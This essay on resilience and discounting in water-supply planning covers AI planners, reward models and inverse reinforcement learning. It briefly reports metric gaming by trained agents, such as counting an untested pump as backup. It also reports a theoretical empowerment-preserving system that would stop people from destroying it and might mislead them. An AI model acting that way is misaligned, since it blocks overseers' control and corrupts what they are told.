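Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solve a version of the model exactly, and in their solution the best patch area is four times larger where sparks are eight times rarer. Suppose a forest has a dry half with 1-hectare patches and a wet half with 4-hectare patches, and the dry half gets eight times as many sparks. The average fire burns 1.3 hectares. If the climate changes so that the same total number of sparks is split equally between the halves, the average fire burns 2.5 hectares. If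 the halves swap spark rates instead, it burns 3.7 hectares.

Carlson and Doyle say they don't mean their model to describe real forests, but they see the same pattern in power grids and computer networks, which survive most disturbances but occasionally collapse because of a trivial one. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) looked for this pattern, which they describe as "robust yet fragile", in three models of how cells divide.

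The usual remedy is to accept less than the maximum yield. Newman and colleagues calculate how much yield a planner gives up by being averse to large losses, much as the insurance argument recommends. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, average yield falls from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate aversion and to 0.888 with strong aversion, while very large fires become much rarer. They expect the smaller patches to also limit the damage from gaps in firebreaks and from unexpected sparks, but they did not test this. They warn that the loss of yield could be larger in other models. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, find that no design for a network with linear dynamics can have both the best performance and the best robustness.

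The forest result weakens the case for treating resilience as a goal separate from welfare. A planner who has an ordinary aversion to large losses and considers only known shocks already chooses a design that should handle many unknown shocks better. A resilience engineer can answer that the planner still has to know how large a loss could be, and that people learn this late when a shock comes from outside the model.

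### Measures a planner can compute

A designer needs numbers to use any of this in an objective. *Spare capacity* is the share of crews, pumps or storage not in use, ideally measured on a bad day rather than an average one. *Recovery time*, a measure of engineering resilience, is how long the system takes to return to normal after a given shock. *Distance to a threshold* is the natural measure of ecological resilience. If an aquifer stands 12 metres above the level at which its structure would collapse, and falls by half a metre a year, the city has 24 years to act. A dry year that lowers it by an extra three metres removes six of those years.

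The difficulty, as in pricing a stock of resilience, is knowing where the threshold lies. *Setting up the physical principles of resilience in a model of the Earth system* (Bertolami and Nyström, 2026) explains that those who set planetary boundaries deal with this by placing the boundary at a cautious distance from the estimated threshold.

The earthquake engineer Michel Bruneau and co-authors proposed a measure in 2003 that combines the depth of a failure with its length. If Q(t) is the percentage of normal service at time t, the loss of resilience is

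∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt

from the moment of the shock until full recovery. On a graph, this is the area between full service and actual service.

Suppose a burst main cuts a city's water supply to 40% of normal, and repairs restore it steadily over 30 days. The lost supply is the area of a triangle, ½ × 60 × 30 = 900 percentage-days, or nine days' normal supply. The city could buy a reserve that holds eight days' supply and can deliver up to 30% of normal demand. Supply would then fall only to 70% and return to normal in 15 days, for a loss of 2.25 days. Or the city could pay for extra crews who finish the repair in 7.5 days, for the same loss. The table compares the two purchases after this shock and two others. One is a shutdown that cuts supply to zero, after which repairs restore it steadily over 30 days. The other is a drought that holds supply at 40% for 30 days.

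| | Burst main | Total shutdown | Drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| Reserve | 2.25 | 7.35 | 10 |
| Extra crews | 2.25 | 3.75 | 18 |

*Full days of supply lost. The crews work four times as fast as usual, but cannot repair a drought.*

A planner that scored designs only on burst mains would rate the two purchases equally. But crews are better in the shutdown and the reserve is better in the drought, so a city that expects surprises has a reason to buy some of each. The single figure also hides differences within one shock. After the burst main, supply never drops below 70% with the reserve, but with the crews it stays under half for more than a day. If hospitals need half the normal flow, the loss of 2.25 days with the crews is worse than the same loss with the reserve.

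### Buying resilience under a budget

A planner that has a measure can try to maximise it. *Optimisation of tipping pathways in a spatially heterogeneous world* (Faure Ragani and Bastiaansen, 2026) does this for a simple mathematical model in which each place along a line can be in a good or a bad state. Damage can spread from place to place, much as bare ground spreads into vegetation in drylands. Outside pressure on the whole line rises, and some places face more of it than others. The planner has a fixed budget for changing local conditions.

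In the first test, the middle of the line is under the most pressure. Without help, the middle tips into the bad state when the general pressure reaches −0.09 on the model's scale. The best use of the budget delays this until 0.63, by which point the unaided line would have collapsed completely. The program uses the whole budget near the middle to hold local pressure just below the tipping threshold. The outer parts get no help but survive because no damage spreads to them from the middle.

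Faure Ragani and Bastiaansen also start from a line that is already half in the bad state. In one version with uneven conditions, a small budget stops the damage from spreading, and a budget a little over twice as large reverses it along the entire line. A line with uniform conditions recovers only slightly with the same budget. Uneven conditions help because the program can push the boundary of the damage a short way, to a place from which it retreats on its own.

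The journal editorial *Perspectives on Robustness and Resilience of Complex Networks* describes a study that applied this kind of optimisation to a grid of wind power plants, so that the grid would lose less output when the wind is uncertain or someone attacks the communication links between plants.

These methods give resilience a definite place in an objective, but they bring back the forest problem. The planner on the line is given the pressure at every point and spends its whole budget where the model predicts damage would begin. If that prediction is wrong, the budget protects a spot that was already safe. A designer can check for this by moving the shocks after the program has chosen its plan, and preferring plans whose results get worse slowly.

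### Keeping people's goals within reach

Resilience engineers keep spare capacity because they cannot list every possible shock. Similarly, some AI researchers want machines to keep people's options open because nobody can list everything people will want.

The first proposals were *impact penalties*, which reduce a program's reward when it changes the world too much. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, a penalty for making states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. In 2020, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises a program for changing its ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Draining an aquifer would reduce the program's reward even if nobody had mentioned aquifers. But the basic version penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so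 it could also discourage the program from building a reserve. Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that both penalties measure what the machine can still do. A program managing a water system could keep full control of every valve while residents lost any say over their supply.

Later work applies the measurement to people. Heitzig and Potham propose an AI system that acts to preserve people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide variety of possible goals. The system does not infer which goals people actually have. It estimates the probability that a person would reach each possible goal by trying, giving less weight to goals that would take longer. It then squares these weighted probabilities, or uses another exponent above 1, to favour reliable options, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can bring about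 any one of eight outcomes for certain has three bits of power.

The system then combines everyone's power at one moment into a single figure, P, that gives most weight to the people with least. At one setting, taking away a person's last bit of choice is so bad that no gain to three others who also started with one bit could make up for it. Finally, it combines the present and all later moments:

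L = −log₂ E[(2^(−ηP₀) + γ2^(−ηP₁) + γ²2^(−ηP₂) + …)^ρ]

Here P₀ is people's combined power now, P₁ is their power one step later, and E is the average over possible futures. Each term in the inner brackets measures powerlessness, which grows as P falls. The system prefers actions that make L large, and so keep powerlessness small.

Besides the discount factor γ, the formula has two parameters, η and ρ. A high η, or *intertemporal inequality aversion*, favours steady power over plenty now and little later. A high ρ, or aversion to uncertainty, gives more weight to the futures in which people end up with the least power.

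Suppose residents can have 4 bits of power this year and 4 next year, or pump the aquifer harder and have 6 this year and 2 next. A plain discounted sum with γ at 0.9 scores the pumping higher, at 7.8 against 7.6. With η and ρ at 1, the formula gives 3.1 for the steady plan and 2.1 for the pumping. Under the formula, no gain this year, however large, would make up for the fall to 2 bits next year. It therefore works somewhat like a precautionary limit, but nobody has to set the limit separately.

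To see what ρ does, suppose that total powerlessness, the sum in the inner brackets, will certainly be 0.2 under one plan, but is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 under another. When ρ is 1, the plans tie. When ρ is 2, the system compares 0.04 with 0.05 and chooses the certain plan. Setting ρ to 1 is more practical in one respect, since only then can the system calculate L one step at a time, as in an ordinary Markov decision process.

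The discount factor matters as much here as in the welfare sum. With γ at 0.9 a year and η at 1, residents would have to be 7.6 bits worse off in year 50 for that year to count as much as this one. For a single resident, that can be the difference between 194 reachable goals and one. With γ at 0.99, a loss of 0.7 bits is enough. Heitzig and Potham derive most of the formula from general principles, but one of these is impatience, which holds that it is better for people to have power sooner. This is the pure time preference that Ramsey thought indefensible, and it requires γ to be below 1. Their principles also allow a plain discounted sum of power, but they chose a positive η because they wanted the system to reduce inequality over time, which is a moral choice like any other choice of weights.

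Heitzig and Potham use simplified situations to work out how such a system would probably behave. It would hesitate before irreversible actions. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and delay does little harm, the system would ask for confirmation once and then obey. It would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, since destruction would permanently end its help. It might make people dependent on it, or mislead them about one another if that helped them to reach their goals. To discourage dependence, a designer can make the system plan as if it could break down at any time. This precaution fits resilience engineering, because a city whose staff have forgotten how to run the pumps is fragile even if the AI runs them well.

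The power measure can also constrain a system that has another objective. For instance, a water planner could minimise bills but take only actions that would leave people's long-term power at least as great as if today's level lasted forever.

The proposal is still theoretical. Heitzig and Potham leave tests in realistic settings to later work and call for independent attempts to find its faults. A notable weakness for resilience is that the system relies on a model of what can happen to people, even though it doesn't need information about what they want. If the model omits the chemical spill, the system gives a reserve no credit for keeping people's goals within reach after one.

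### How much resilience, and for whom

Resilience engineers explain why slack is valuable, but their theory does not specify how much it is worth. Idle crews and half-empty tanks cost money that the city could spend on clinics. With a fixed budget, like the one Faure Ragani and Bastiaansen use, whoever sets the budget still has to decide how much slack is worth.

A planner can work out how frequent shocks must be to justify the extra crews without predicting what the shocks will be. Suppose the crews cost 1 million a year and a full day without water costs the city 5 million. After a burst main, the crews save 6.75 days of supply, worth about 34 million, so they pay for themselves if a shock of that size comes more often than once in 34 years. Someone still has to judge whether surprises are that frequent, and a city that has had three in the past 30 years has some basis for judging.

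The measures are also easier to improve than resilience itself. A utility can shorten its reported recovery time by declaring a repair complete when the water is flowing but not yet safe to drink. It can count a pump that nobody has started in ten years as backup capacity, or count two pumps as separate backups when both depend on the same power line. An AI planner can take the same shortcuts, and trained agents are known to exploit them. Surprise drills make these shortcuts harder to take because the crew has to start the backup pump.

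Bertolami and Nyström stress that resilience is neither good nor bad in itself, since it can preserve an undesirable state as firmly as a desirable one. Scrub that has replaced good pasture is resilient, and so is a water monopoly that survives every attempt at reform. An objective that rewards resilience in general would protect both, even if it measured resilience accurately.

Protecting some can also leave others exposed. In another of their tests, Faure Ragani and Bastiaansen have the program delay a late stage of the collapse, when the right side of the line has already gone. It uses its whole budget on the left, including a narrow barrier that stops the damage from spreading, and does nothing for the right. This is sensible on a line of numbers, but in a river basin it could mean a secure city and dry farms downstream, and the system would still count as more resilient.

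## Learning the weights from people's choices

A city that wants to know how much spare capacity is worth can ask the residents who would pay for it. Under this approach, a program estimates the weights in the objective from what people choose or say they prefer, so the designer does not set them. The planner then acts on the estimate.

The best argument for learning the weights from residents' choices is that residents bear the consequences. They pay the higher bills, and they or their children go without water if the supply fails. Experts have no special stake in the outcome, and they disagree. The economists whom Drupp and colleagues surveyed recommended discount rates from 0 to 10%. In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski (2025) worries that economists often study measures of social welfare that are remote from what the members of a society want.

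People can also judge cases they could not put into a formula. Few residents could name their elasticity of marginal utility, but many could say whether they would pay 5 more a month to halve the chance of a month without water in 20 years. If enough residents answer enough questions like this, a program may find weights that fit their answers, including weights on things no economist had thought to list.

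Planners seldom use people's choices to set the weights for fairness between generations. Manski observes that researchers could in principle ask people alive today, "but that is not the practice". Instead, researchers choose the discount rate themselves.

### Where the evidence can come from

Economists have long used *revealed choices*, meaning what people do with their own money. Suppose a household can buy a rainwater tank for 1,000 that would save it 150 a year for ten years. The tank pays for itself at any discount rate below about 8%, so a household that declines seems to discount at more than 8%. Insurance purchases similarly give evidence about attitudes to risk. People have no reason to pretend in these choices because their own money is at stake. But a household may decline because it rents its home, has no savings or has never heard of the tank, and an observer could mistake any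 of these reasons for impatience.

In a *stated-preference survey*, a researcher describes a hypothetical choice and asks people what they would do. The choice can involve public goods and long delays, which are rarely part of what people buy and sell. The researcher varies the cost, the benefit and the delay, then estimates the weights that best explain the answers.

Comparing two plans is easier than naming a sum of money. A respondent sees two plans, each with a bill and a risk of failure, and picks one. The program gives each plan a score, V, from a formula or neural network with adjustable weights, and usually assumes that

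P(a person prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

If the scores are equal, the program predicts that half of the respondents will choose A. If A leads by 1, it predicts about 73%, and if A leads by 3, about 95%. The program adjusts its weights until these predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. The result is a *reward model*, which can also score plans that nobody has compared. AI companies use the same method to train language models on people's choices between two replies. Hauser describes 40 million paired choices that Awad and colleagues gathered about whose lives a self-driving car should save. People around the world agreed on some points and differed widely on others.

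A reward model is least reliable for plans unlike the ones people compared. If every question was about the next 20 years, its score for outcomes in year 50 is a guess, and a planner that searches for the highest score will tend to find plans that the reward model overrates. Having a language model answer the questions instead of residents would save money, but the language model's own time preferences would then influence the weights.

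*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour over time. Instead of looking for the best policy for a given reward, a program observes someone's policy and works back to the reward. It could, for example, watch experienced managers run a reservoir and infer how they weigh cost against the danger of running dry. To do this, it needs an assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do. A common one is that people usually choose good actions but sometimes make mistakes, so that

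probability of an action ∝ e^(βQ)

where Q is the discounted reward the person can expect after taking the action, and a higher β means fewer mistakes.

Finally, a city can convene a *deliberative panel*, whose members study and debate the evidence before giving a judgement. A panel produces few answers, but its members have had time to think about them.

### What people say when someone asks

People's answers to questions about their own money are a poor guide to how a planner should weight the future. Growiec and Prettner cite research estimating that adults discount the future at about 33% a year on average and are even less patient about health. They note that this is hard to reconcile with economy-wide interest rates. At 33%, the expected loss of 300 million in year 50 is worth about 190 today (not 190 million). A resident who understood this calculation would be unlikely to endorse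 it.

Yamamura and Ohtake (2026), in *Time Preference and Tax Burden Acceptance*, asked people in Japan how much they would need in a month's time to give up 10,000 yen today. The average answer was 11,676 yen, a premium of about 17%. Compounded at that monthly rate, the sum would grow more than sixfold in a year. Yamamura and Ohtake note that such answers also reflect whether people trust the payment to arrive and how complicated the choice seems.

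About 12,000 of their respondents also considered a public trade-off. They had to suppose that the consumption tax would otherwise reach 40% in 30 years, and that each percentage point added now would take one point off the future rate. On average they accepted 7.5%, and 31% chose the lowest answer on offer, 1%. Someone who cares about the future could reasonably give a low answer and save instead, because the trade earns no interest, while one unit saved at 2% grows to 1.8 in 30 years. The respondents' average age was 48, and the older ones could expect most of the benefit to go to other people.

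Yamamura and Ohtake then asked how much tax people would pay if the money went straight to others with much lower incomes. People who had demanded more for waiting a month were willing to pay less tax in both cases, and the link was stronger for the transfer to poorer people, which involves no delay. The usual measure of impatience therefore seems to capture self-interest as well. A program that used this measure as a discount rate would count some of people's selfishness as impatience.

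Turning answers into a usable rate can also bring the experts back in. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, estimated values for the Ramsey rule from a survey of 79,273 people in 76 countries. The survey combined a general question about giving something up today with a series of trade-offs between today and a year from now. It produced an index of patience, which has no natural conversion into a yearly percentage. Dong and colleagues therefore scaled the index to match the range of answers that Drupp and colleagues had collected from economists. The public determined who counts as more patient than whom, but the economists determined by how much. (How to combine people who differ in patience is a separate problem.)

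People's answers can depend heavily on how a researcher asks. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 British adults how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point on a scale from 0 to 10. If raising it from 2 to 3 counts as 100, the median value of raising it from 9 to 10 was 49. This question is about inequality rather than time, but a planner needs such a weight to decide whose bills may rise. About a fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense at all, and their answers gave slightly more weight to already satisfied people. Those who understood the questions gave much more weight to the dissatisfied. Layard and Oparina compare their result with one that Cooper and colleagues obtained from gambles. If moving someone from 2 to 4 counts as 100, moving someone from 8 to 10 counts as more than 50 in the survey,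 but only about 2 to 12 in the gambles.

Official research on water bills already covers the trade-off between generations. Ofwat's *Guidance Acceptability and affordability of PR24 business plans* (2023) sets out what water companies in England and Wales should ask business customers about their plans. One question offers a choice between raising bills sooner, which spreads the increases across generations, and raising them later, "putting more of the increases onto younger and future bill-payers". The wording makes clear who would pay, but it also hints at which answer is more respectable. Because the question gives no amounts, the answers can show which option people prefer but not how strongly. Someone who prefers to pay sooner when the totals are equal might change their mind if waiting made the project a third cheaper.

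People's opinions can be unstable even when they know the amounts. *2 in 5 households say they will find it difficult to afford*, from the water consumer body CCW, describes a study of 9,500 households' views on £88 billion of investment. On average, 75% found their own company's plan acceptable, but only 58% did after being reminded of the bill rises they had seen earlier in the study.

Some Japanese researchers ask people to answer on behalf of the future. Fuchigami, Ikenaga and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking from the perspective of imaginary future generations changes the public perception*, surveyed households in Suita, a city near Osaka with many ageing water pipes. Respondents first answered as themselves, then read two pages asking them to imagine they had travelled to 2050 without getting older, and answered again. Looking back from 2050, they found the water rates of 2022 cheaper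 and were more willing to pay higher ones. But planners need to know how much more people would pay, and among the 201 people who gave usable amounts from both viewpoints, the average acceptable rise went only from 30% to 33%, a difference that could easily be chance. Because everyone answered as themselves first, some of the change in attitude may also come from answering twice or from guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

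*Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply* (Hara, Ikenaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer exercise with 15 employees of Suita's water bureau. The staff discussed the city's future as themselves, reviewed a decision from 30 years earlier, and then spent three sessions speaking as people of 2050. From that viewpoint, they proposed different measures and used different criteria to choose them. But all 15 went through the same sequence, so the extra ten hours of discussion could explain part of the change.

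A much larger panel met in the European Union. Winzer (2026), in *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness*, reports that its 150 members were selected at random from every member state and that it influenced a strategy published in March 2026. According to the European Commission's *Citizens deliver recommendations to foster fairness across generations*, the panel met over three weekends in autumn 2025 and made 24 recommendations on subjects including safe homes, food security and education. A planner can learn what to care about from recommendations, but to learn weights, a program would also need the panel's choices between plans with stated costs and risks.

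### One choice, two explanations

Better surveys would remove some of these problems, but not the more basic one that different weights can lead to the same choice. Suppose a resident chooses to pay 100 today for protection against a supply failure in year 20. The resident may be patient and regard the failure as a moderate loss, or be impatient and regard it as a disaster. Finding out the most the resident would pay, say 120, does not settle which is true, because both residents in the table have that same maximum.

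| | Patient resident | Impatient resident |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 1% | 7% |
| Loss if the supply fails | 146 | 464 |
| Most they would pay today for protection in year 5 | 139 | 331 |
| Most they would pay today for protection in year 20 | 120 | 120 |
| Most they would pay today for protection in year 50 | 89 | 16 |

The planner needs to identify the right explanation when it considers protection at another date. If protection in year 50 costs 50 per resident, it is worth buying only for the patient resident, but if protection in year 5 costs 200, it is worth buying only for the impatient one.

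Watching people act over time leads to the same difficulty. In Rawat's bus-engine example, a manager with a discount factor of 0.5 never replaces the engine when a replacement costs 0.5. A manager with a factor of 0.9 never does either if a replacement costs more than about 1.1, perhaps because it disrupts the timetable. An observer who sees only that the manager never replaces the engine cannot tell whether the manager cares little about the future or faces a high replacement cost.

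### Preferences that reverse

Both residents in the table discount by the same percentage every year. Much research on behaviour suggests that real people do not. They discount steeply over short delays and gently over long ones, a pattern called *hyperbolic discounting*. In its simplest form, the weight on a reward t years away is

1/(1 + kt)

With k at 1, next year counts for half as much as this year, but year 11 counts for only 8% less than year 10.

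This can make people reverse their plans. Suppose a repair costs residents 100 and prevents a loss of 180 one year later. If the work starts in five years, a resident whose k is 1 values it at −100/6 + 180/7, or about +9, and supports it. If the work starts today, the same resident values it at −100 + 180/2, or −10, and opposes it. If a council consulted this resident every year, the resident would support the repair each time, but only if it started in a later year. Someone who discounts exponentially, by a fixed percentage a year, would keep to the plan, as would a planner that follows Koopmans's principles.

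*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that people with the same wants and the same discounting can behave differently. In its example, joining a gym costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefit a step after that is 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so it looks better than staying at home. But once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better. A *resolute* person keeps to the original plan and exercises. A *naïve* person joins and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees this and never joins.

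A planner must learn either the judgements people make in advance or the ones they make on the day. People judging in advance are less tempted by immediate savings, but a resident who agreed to a bill rise and then opposes it when it arrives may have lost a job in the meantime, which is a good reason to reconsider. If only the date has changed, as with the repair, the planner should follow the advance judgement, because otherwise it will put off worthwhile work forever. However, a program that has data only on the reversal cannot determine whether temptation or hardship caused it.

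People's answers can also conflict for reasons other than hyperbolic discounting. Some households in CCW's study accepted a plan and then rejected it after a reminder, and people in Suita judged the same water rates differently when they took the viewpoint of 2050 instead of 2022. A designer who trains a planner on one set of answers is deciding which of the residents' opinions should count.

### What behaviour can reveal

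Skalse and Abate ask how much an observer could learn about such people in very favourable conditions. The world has a finite number of states and actions, and every episode ends after a limited number of steps. The observer knows what each action leads to, how the person discounts, how often they make mistakes, and whether they are naïve or sophisticated. It has unlimited data, so it knows exactly how likely the person is to take each action in each state.

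Even then, the observer learns only how much better or worse each action is than the alternatives in the same state, by the person's own discounted reckoning. Anything that makes every action in a state better or worse by the same amount has no effect on behaviour. Two rewards therefore fit the data equally well if

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q is the value of taking action a in state s, and Φ(s) can be any number for each state. Skalse and Abate prove that this is exactly how much remains unknown about naïve and sophisticated people.

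The gap is harmless if the program is only used to predict the same person's choices in the same situation, but it can matter a great deal when a planner uses the learned reward with a different discount factor. Suppose a household gives next year half the weight of this year and decides not to join a backup water supply. Joining might cost 10 in money and trouble and bring a benefit of 16 next year, for a total of −10 + 8 = −2. Or it might cost only 2 and bring no benefit, which also totals −2. Both explanations predict the same refusal and the same chance that the household joins by mistake. The household's later choices can't distinguish them either, because the benefit would arrive whatever the household did next year. But a planner with a discount factor of 0.9 values joining at −10 + 14.4 = +4.4 on the first explanation and at −2 on the second, so it should connect the household only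 if the first is correct.

Skalse and Abate show that this is normal. If the planner and the person give different weights to the next step, then in nearly every environment, any reward that fits the person's behaviour has an alternative that fits equally well but leads to a different best policy for the planner. If their discounting differs only at longer delays, this still happens in at least one environment.

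The result also applies to exponential discounters. A planner that watches people who discount at 33% a year and then plans at 2% has the same problem as one that watches hyperbolic discounters. This undermines the compromise of learning what people value from their behaviour and taking the discount rate from ethics, because behaviour alone may not contain enough information about those values for the ethical rate to produce the right plan.

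A program will not necessarily learn a misleading reward just because it fits the data. In the backup supply example, a water company that knows joining costs 10 can rule out the second explanation. But that information comes from the company's records rather than the household's behaviour, and there may be no such record for something like the value of feeling secure.

### Asking better questions

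Surveys have an advantage here because researchers can choose the conditions. Asking both residents in the table about year 50 as well as year 20 would distinguish them, since one would pay 89 and the other 16. Adding a third date would show whether their discounting is hyperbolic. Varying the size of the loss would help distinguish impatience from a strong aversion to large losses.

This works only if the resident values the protection equally at each date. A resident of 60 expects to be dead in year 50, and residents of any age may doubt that the utility will keep its promise that long. Either belief would lower what they would pay for protection in year 50, even if they did not discount later welfare. A careful survey therefore has to ask about these beliefs too, or specify who benefits. Asking people to choose for others may also help. Yamamura and Ohtake report that in earlier experiments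 people favoured the present when a decision affected only themselves, but not when they decided for someone else. If so, a public planner would learn more by asking "what should the city do for other residents?" than "what would you pay for yourself?"

Another reply is to build people's biases into the model. In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman designed programs that infer preferences while allowing for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs. In one of their examples, a person sets off for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. A program that assumes consistent planning would infer that the person prefers doughnuts. A program that allows for temptation can also explain the stop as a lapse by someone who prefers the café. If a person takes a long detour around the shop, that is further evidence of temptation.

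The results of Skalse and Abate are consistent with this work, but they show that it depends on restricting the reward. Skalse and Abate assume that the observer has the right model of the bias, and they let the reward take any form. Evans and colleagues restrict the reward, for instance by giving each restaurant a fixed value however the person gets there. Such restrictions can make it possible to recover the reward from behaviour, and they are often sensible for choices like where to eat lunch. For a city's water supply, a designer has to decide whether security matters only when the supply fails or also in the years when it does not, and people's behaviour may fit both assumptions.

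The third reply is to rely on considered judgements instead of quick ones. Yamamura and Ohtake describe an experiment by Tiezzi and Xiao in which people were less willing to support a tax on harmful side effects if the harm came later, mainly because the choice seemed more complicated. Clear information about the trade-off removed the effect. Some apparent impatience may therefore be confusion, which time and explanation can reduce. The responses to Layard and Oparina's survey also suggest that people who struggle with a question can skew the result.

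A considered judgement still depends on who prepares the material. Organisers who open with photographs of a burst water main may get different weights from those who open with a family's unpaid bills. Organisers can check for this by giving two halves of a panel the same evidence in opposite orders and comparing the weights they reach. If the two sets are not similar, the planner should treat the result as a range.

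### People who supply no data

None of these methods can include people who are not yet born. Manski notes that nobody can elicit their preferences, and the people who spoke for 2050 in Suita were adults living in 2022. Any weight a program learns for welfare in the distant future therefore reflects how much people alive today care about those who will live then.

People's regard for future generations may be generous. Yamamura found in earlier work that Japanese people with grandchildren were more likely to support a higher consumption tax. But that regard can also change for reasons unrelated to what future people need. In Dong and colleagues' data, pure time preference is much the same from age 15 to 65 and higher among older people. A planner that kept updating its weights as the population aged might gradually invest less in the future, even if the danger to later residents stayed the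 same.

Asking more people would measure this regard more precisely but would not make it fairer. Hauser points out that self-serving bias can stop people from making sacrifices that would greatly benefit later generations, and that human altruism is often insensitive to how many people it helps. If residents would pay the same amount to protect 1,000 future people as to protect 100,000, a program fitted to their answers would give each person in the larger group a hundredth of the weight it gives each person in the smaller one.

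Hauser suggests that designers could instead start from ethical principles and build a planner that is more impartial than the people it serves. The weight given to the unborn would then not depend on how much living people care about them. But someone alive today would still have to choose the principles, and residents who had to pay for the plan could reasonably ask who gave that person the authority.

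## Setting the weights by public decision

In a democracy, people usually get the authority to set such weights by winning an election or by answering to someone who has. Supporters of public decision think legislatures, regulators or citizens should set the weights openly and in advance. Every planner, whether an official or a program, would then have to use them.

Their case starts from how much the evidence leaves open. Freeman and Groom give plausible values for each part of the British discount rate: 0 or 0.5% for pure time preference, 1 to 1.5 for η, 1% to 1.75% for growth, and a deduction of up to one percentage point for rare disasters. Combined, these give a risk-free rate between zero and 3.1%. With the 1% premium for an average project added, the reserve's protection is worth 182 million at the lowest rate and 40 million at the highest. Research may narrow the range for growth,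 but it can't determine how much a living resident owes an unborn one, and the people who have to pay for that judgment have good reason to want the power to remove whoever made it.

Opponents can also challenge a number that is set in public. In September 2026 the opposition MP Alex Burghart asked how a newly announced cut in the discount rate would affect the cost of Britain's 99-year agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands (UK Parliament, *Chagos Islands*, 2026). Uma Kumaran, answering for the Foreign Office, replied that the payments were still worth £101 million a year in today's money and that only the rate in the calculation had changed. If the payments were level, their present value would be about £2.9 billion at the older Treasury rates and £3.3 billion at the standard rates that Freeman and Groom recommended. So a government that lowers the rate to help hospitals and railways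 also makes its long-term commitments look more expensive, which exposes it to criticism. A designer who sets γ for a single program doesn't face this check.

### How Britain changed its rate

The British change began with complaints about current investment. In 2025 the Treasury reviewed the whole Green Book, partly to see whether it treated projects outside London and the south-east of England fairly. Several stakeholders objected that the size of the discount rate "unfairly undermines" long-term schemes. According to Civil Service World's *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review*, the Treasury in June promised a separate review of the rate and in December named the reviewers.

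Under the terms set out in HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025), Freeman and Groom had full authority over the contents of their report. The Treasury would meet them every month but could not use the meetings to influence their findings, and it kept the final decision on the rate. This is a sensible division of labour because it separates the advice from the decision. But Freeman and Groom had also written the Treasury's previous review, published in 2018, with Michael Spackman.

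Over six months, they surveyed a wide range of stakeholders, held panels with academics from several countries and presented their preliminary conclusions to the Treasury and to observers from public bodies that use the Green Book. Some respondents, including CETEx (2026), a research centre at the London School of Economics, published their survey responses, so outsiders can compare at least part of the evidence with the conclusions. The terms did not provide for a panel of ordinary residents. People who will pay for public projects could influence the result mainly through ministers.

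The report came out on 30 June 2026. On 4 September the Treasury announced that it would cut the rate from 3.5% to 3%, and Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) described the cut as part of a plan to increase investment across the country. The Treasury's full response to the review behind the cut was due with the Budget on 28 October, almost eight weeks after the announcement.

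The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the discount rate cut in the Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York, and promised to review the rate every five years. The Treasury published its formal response the same day.

These announcements do not establish whether the Treasury accepted the separate 1.5% rate for social insurance projects. The university gives the totals without listing the recommendations, and EconoTimes does not describe the response's contents. For the water reserve, that decision matters more than the headline cut, because the reserve is worth building at the social insurance rates but not at the recommended standard rates. A British planner should not assume the lower rate is allowed until the Treasury confirms it.

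### How far a public rate reaches

Government departments and their arm's length bodies must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), last updated on the day of the 2026 Budget, when they propose significant public spending. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have adopted it, and many English councils require it. These rules apply to the proposal, so a department that used a program to write its business case would have to use the same rate. But they do not cover a private water company spending its customers' money, so its regulator would have to impose the rate separately.

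Other public bodies may not follow at once either. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, three health economists discuss what the cut means for NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service in England should pay for. They find it unclear what principle NICE's own discount rate is based on. One of them, Stuart Mealing, serves on a NICE committee and says that the rate determines whether a benefit 20 years away gets proper weight or is "practically written off". The cut raises the weight on such a benefit modestly, from 0.50 to 0.55.

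The Treasury describes the Green Book as a framework for advice that does not set objectives or make policy decisions. That description is fair when a minister reads the advice and then decides. The distinction between advice and decisions is much weaker for an AI planner, because a new discount rate can change the plan without a minister changing the goal.

### The American reversal

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issues federal agencies the main American guidance on analysing regulations, Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, agencies had to discount future costs and benefits at both 3% and 7%. In November 2023, under President Biden, the office replaced these with a single default rate of 2%. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the office, in Executive Order 14192, to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version. The revision had applied to most final rules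 only since the start of 2025, so it governed them for about a month.

A reversal like this would be costly for anything that takes a long time to build. Suppose the city's planner had to apply these rates to the four-stage reserve, where each stage costs 25 million. At 2%, the first two stages are worth 52 and 30 million, so the planner builds both. At 3%, only the first is worth building, and at 7% none is. A city that starts building under one administration could stop halfway under the next, even though its pipes, climate and residents had not changed.

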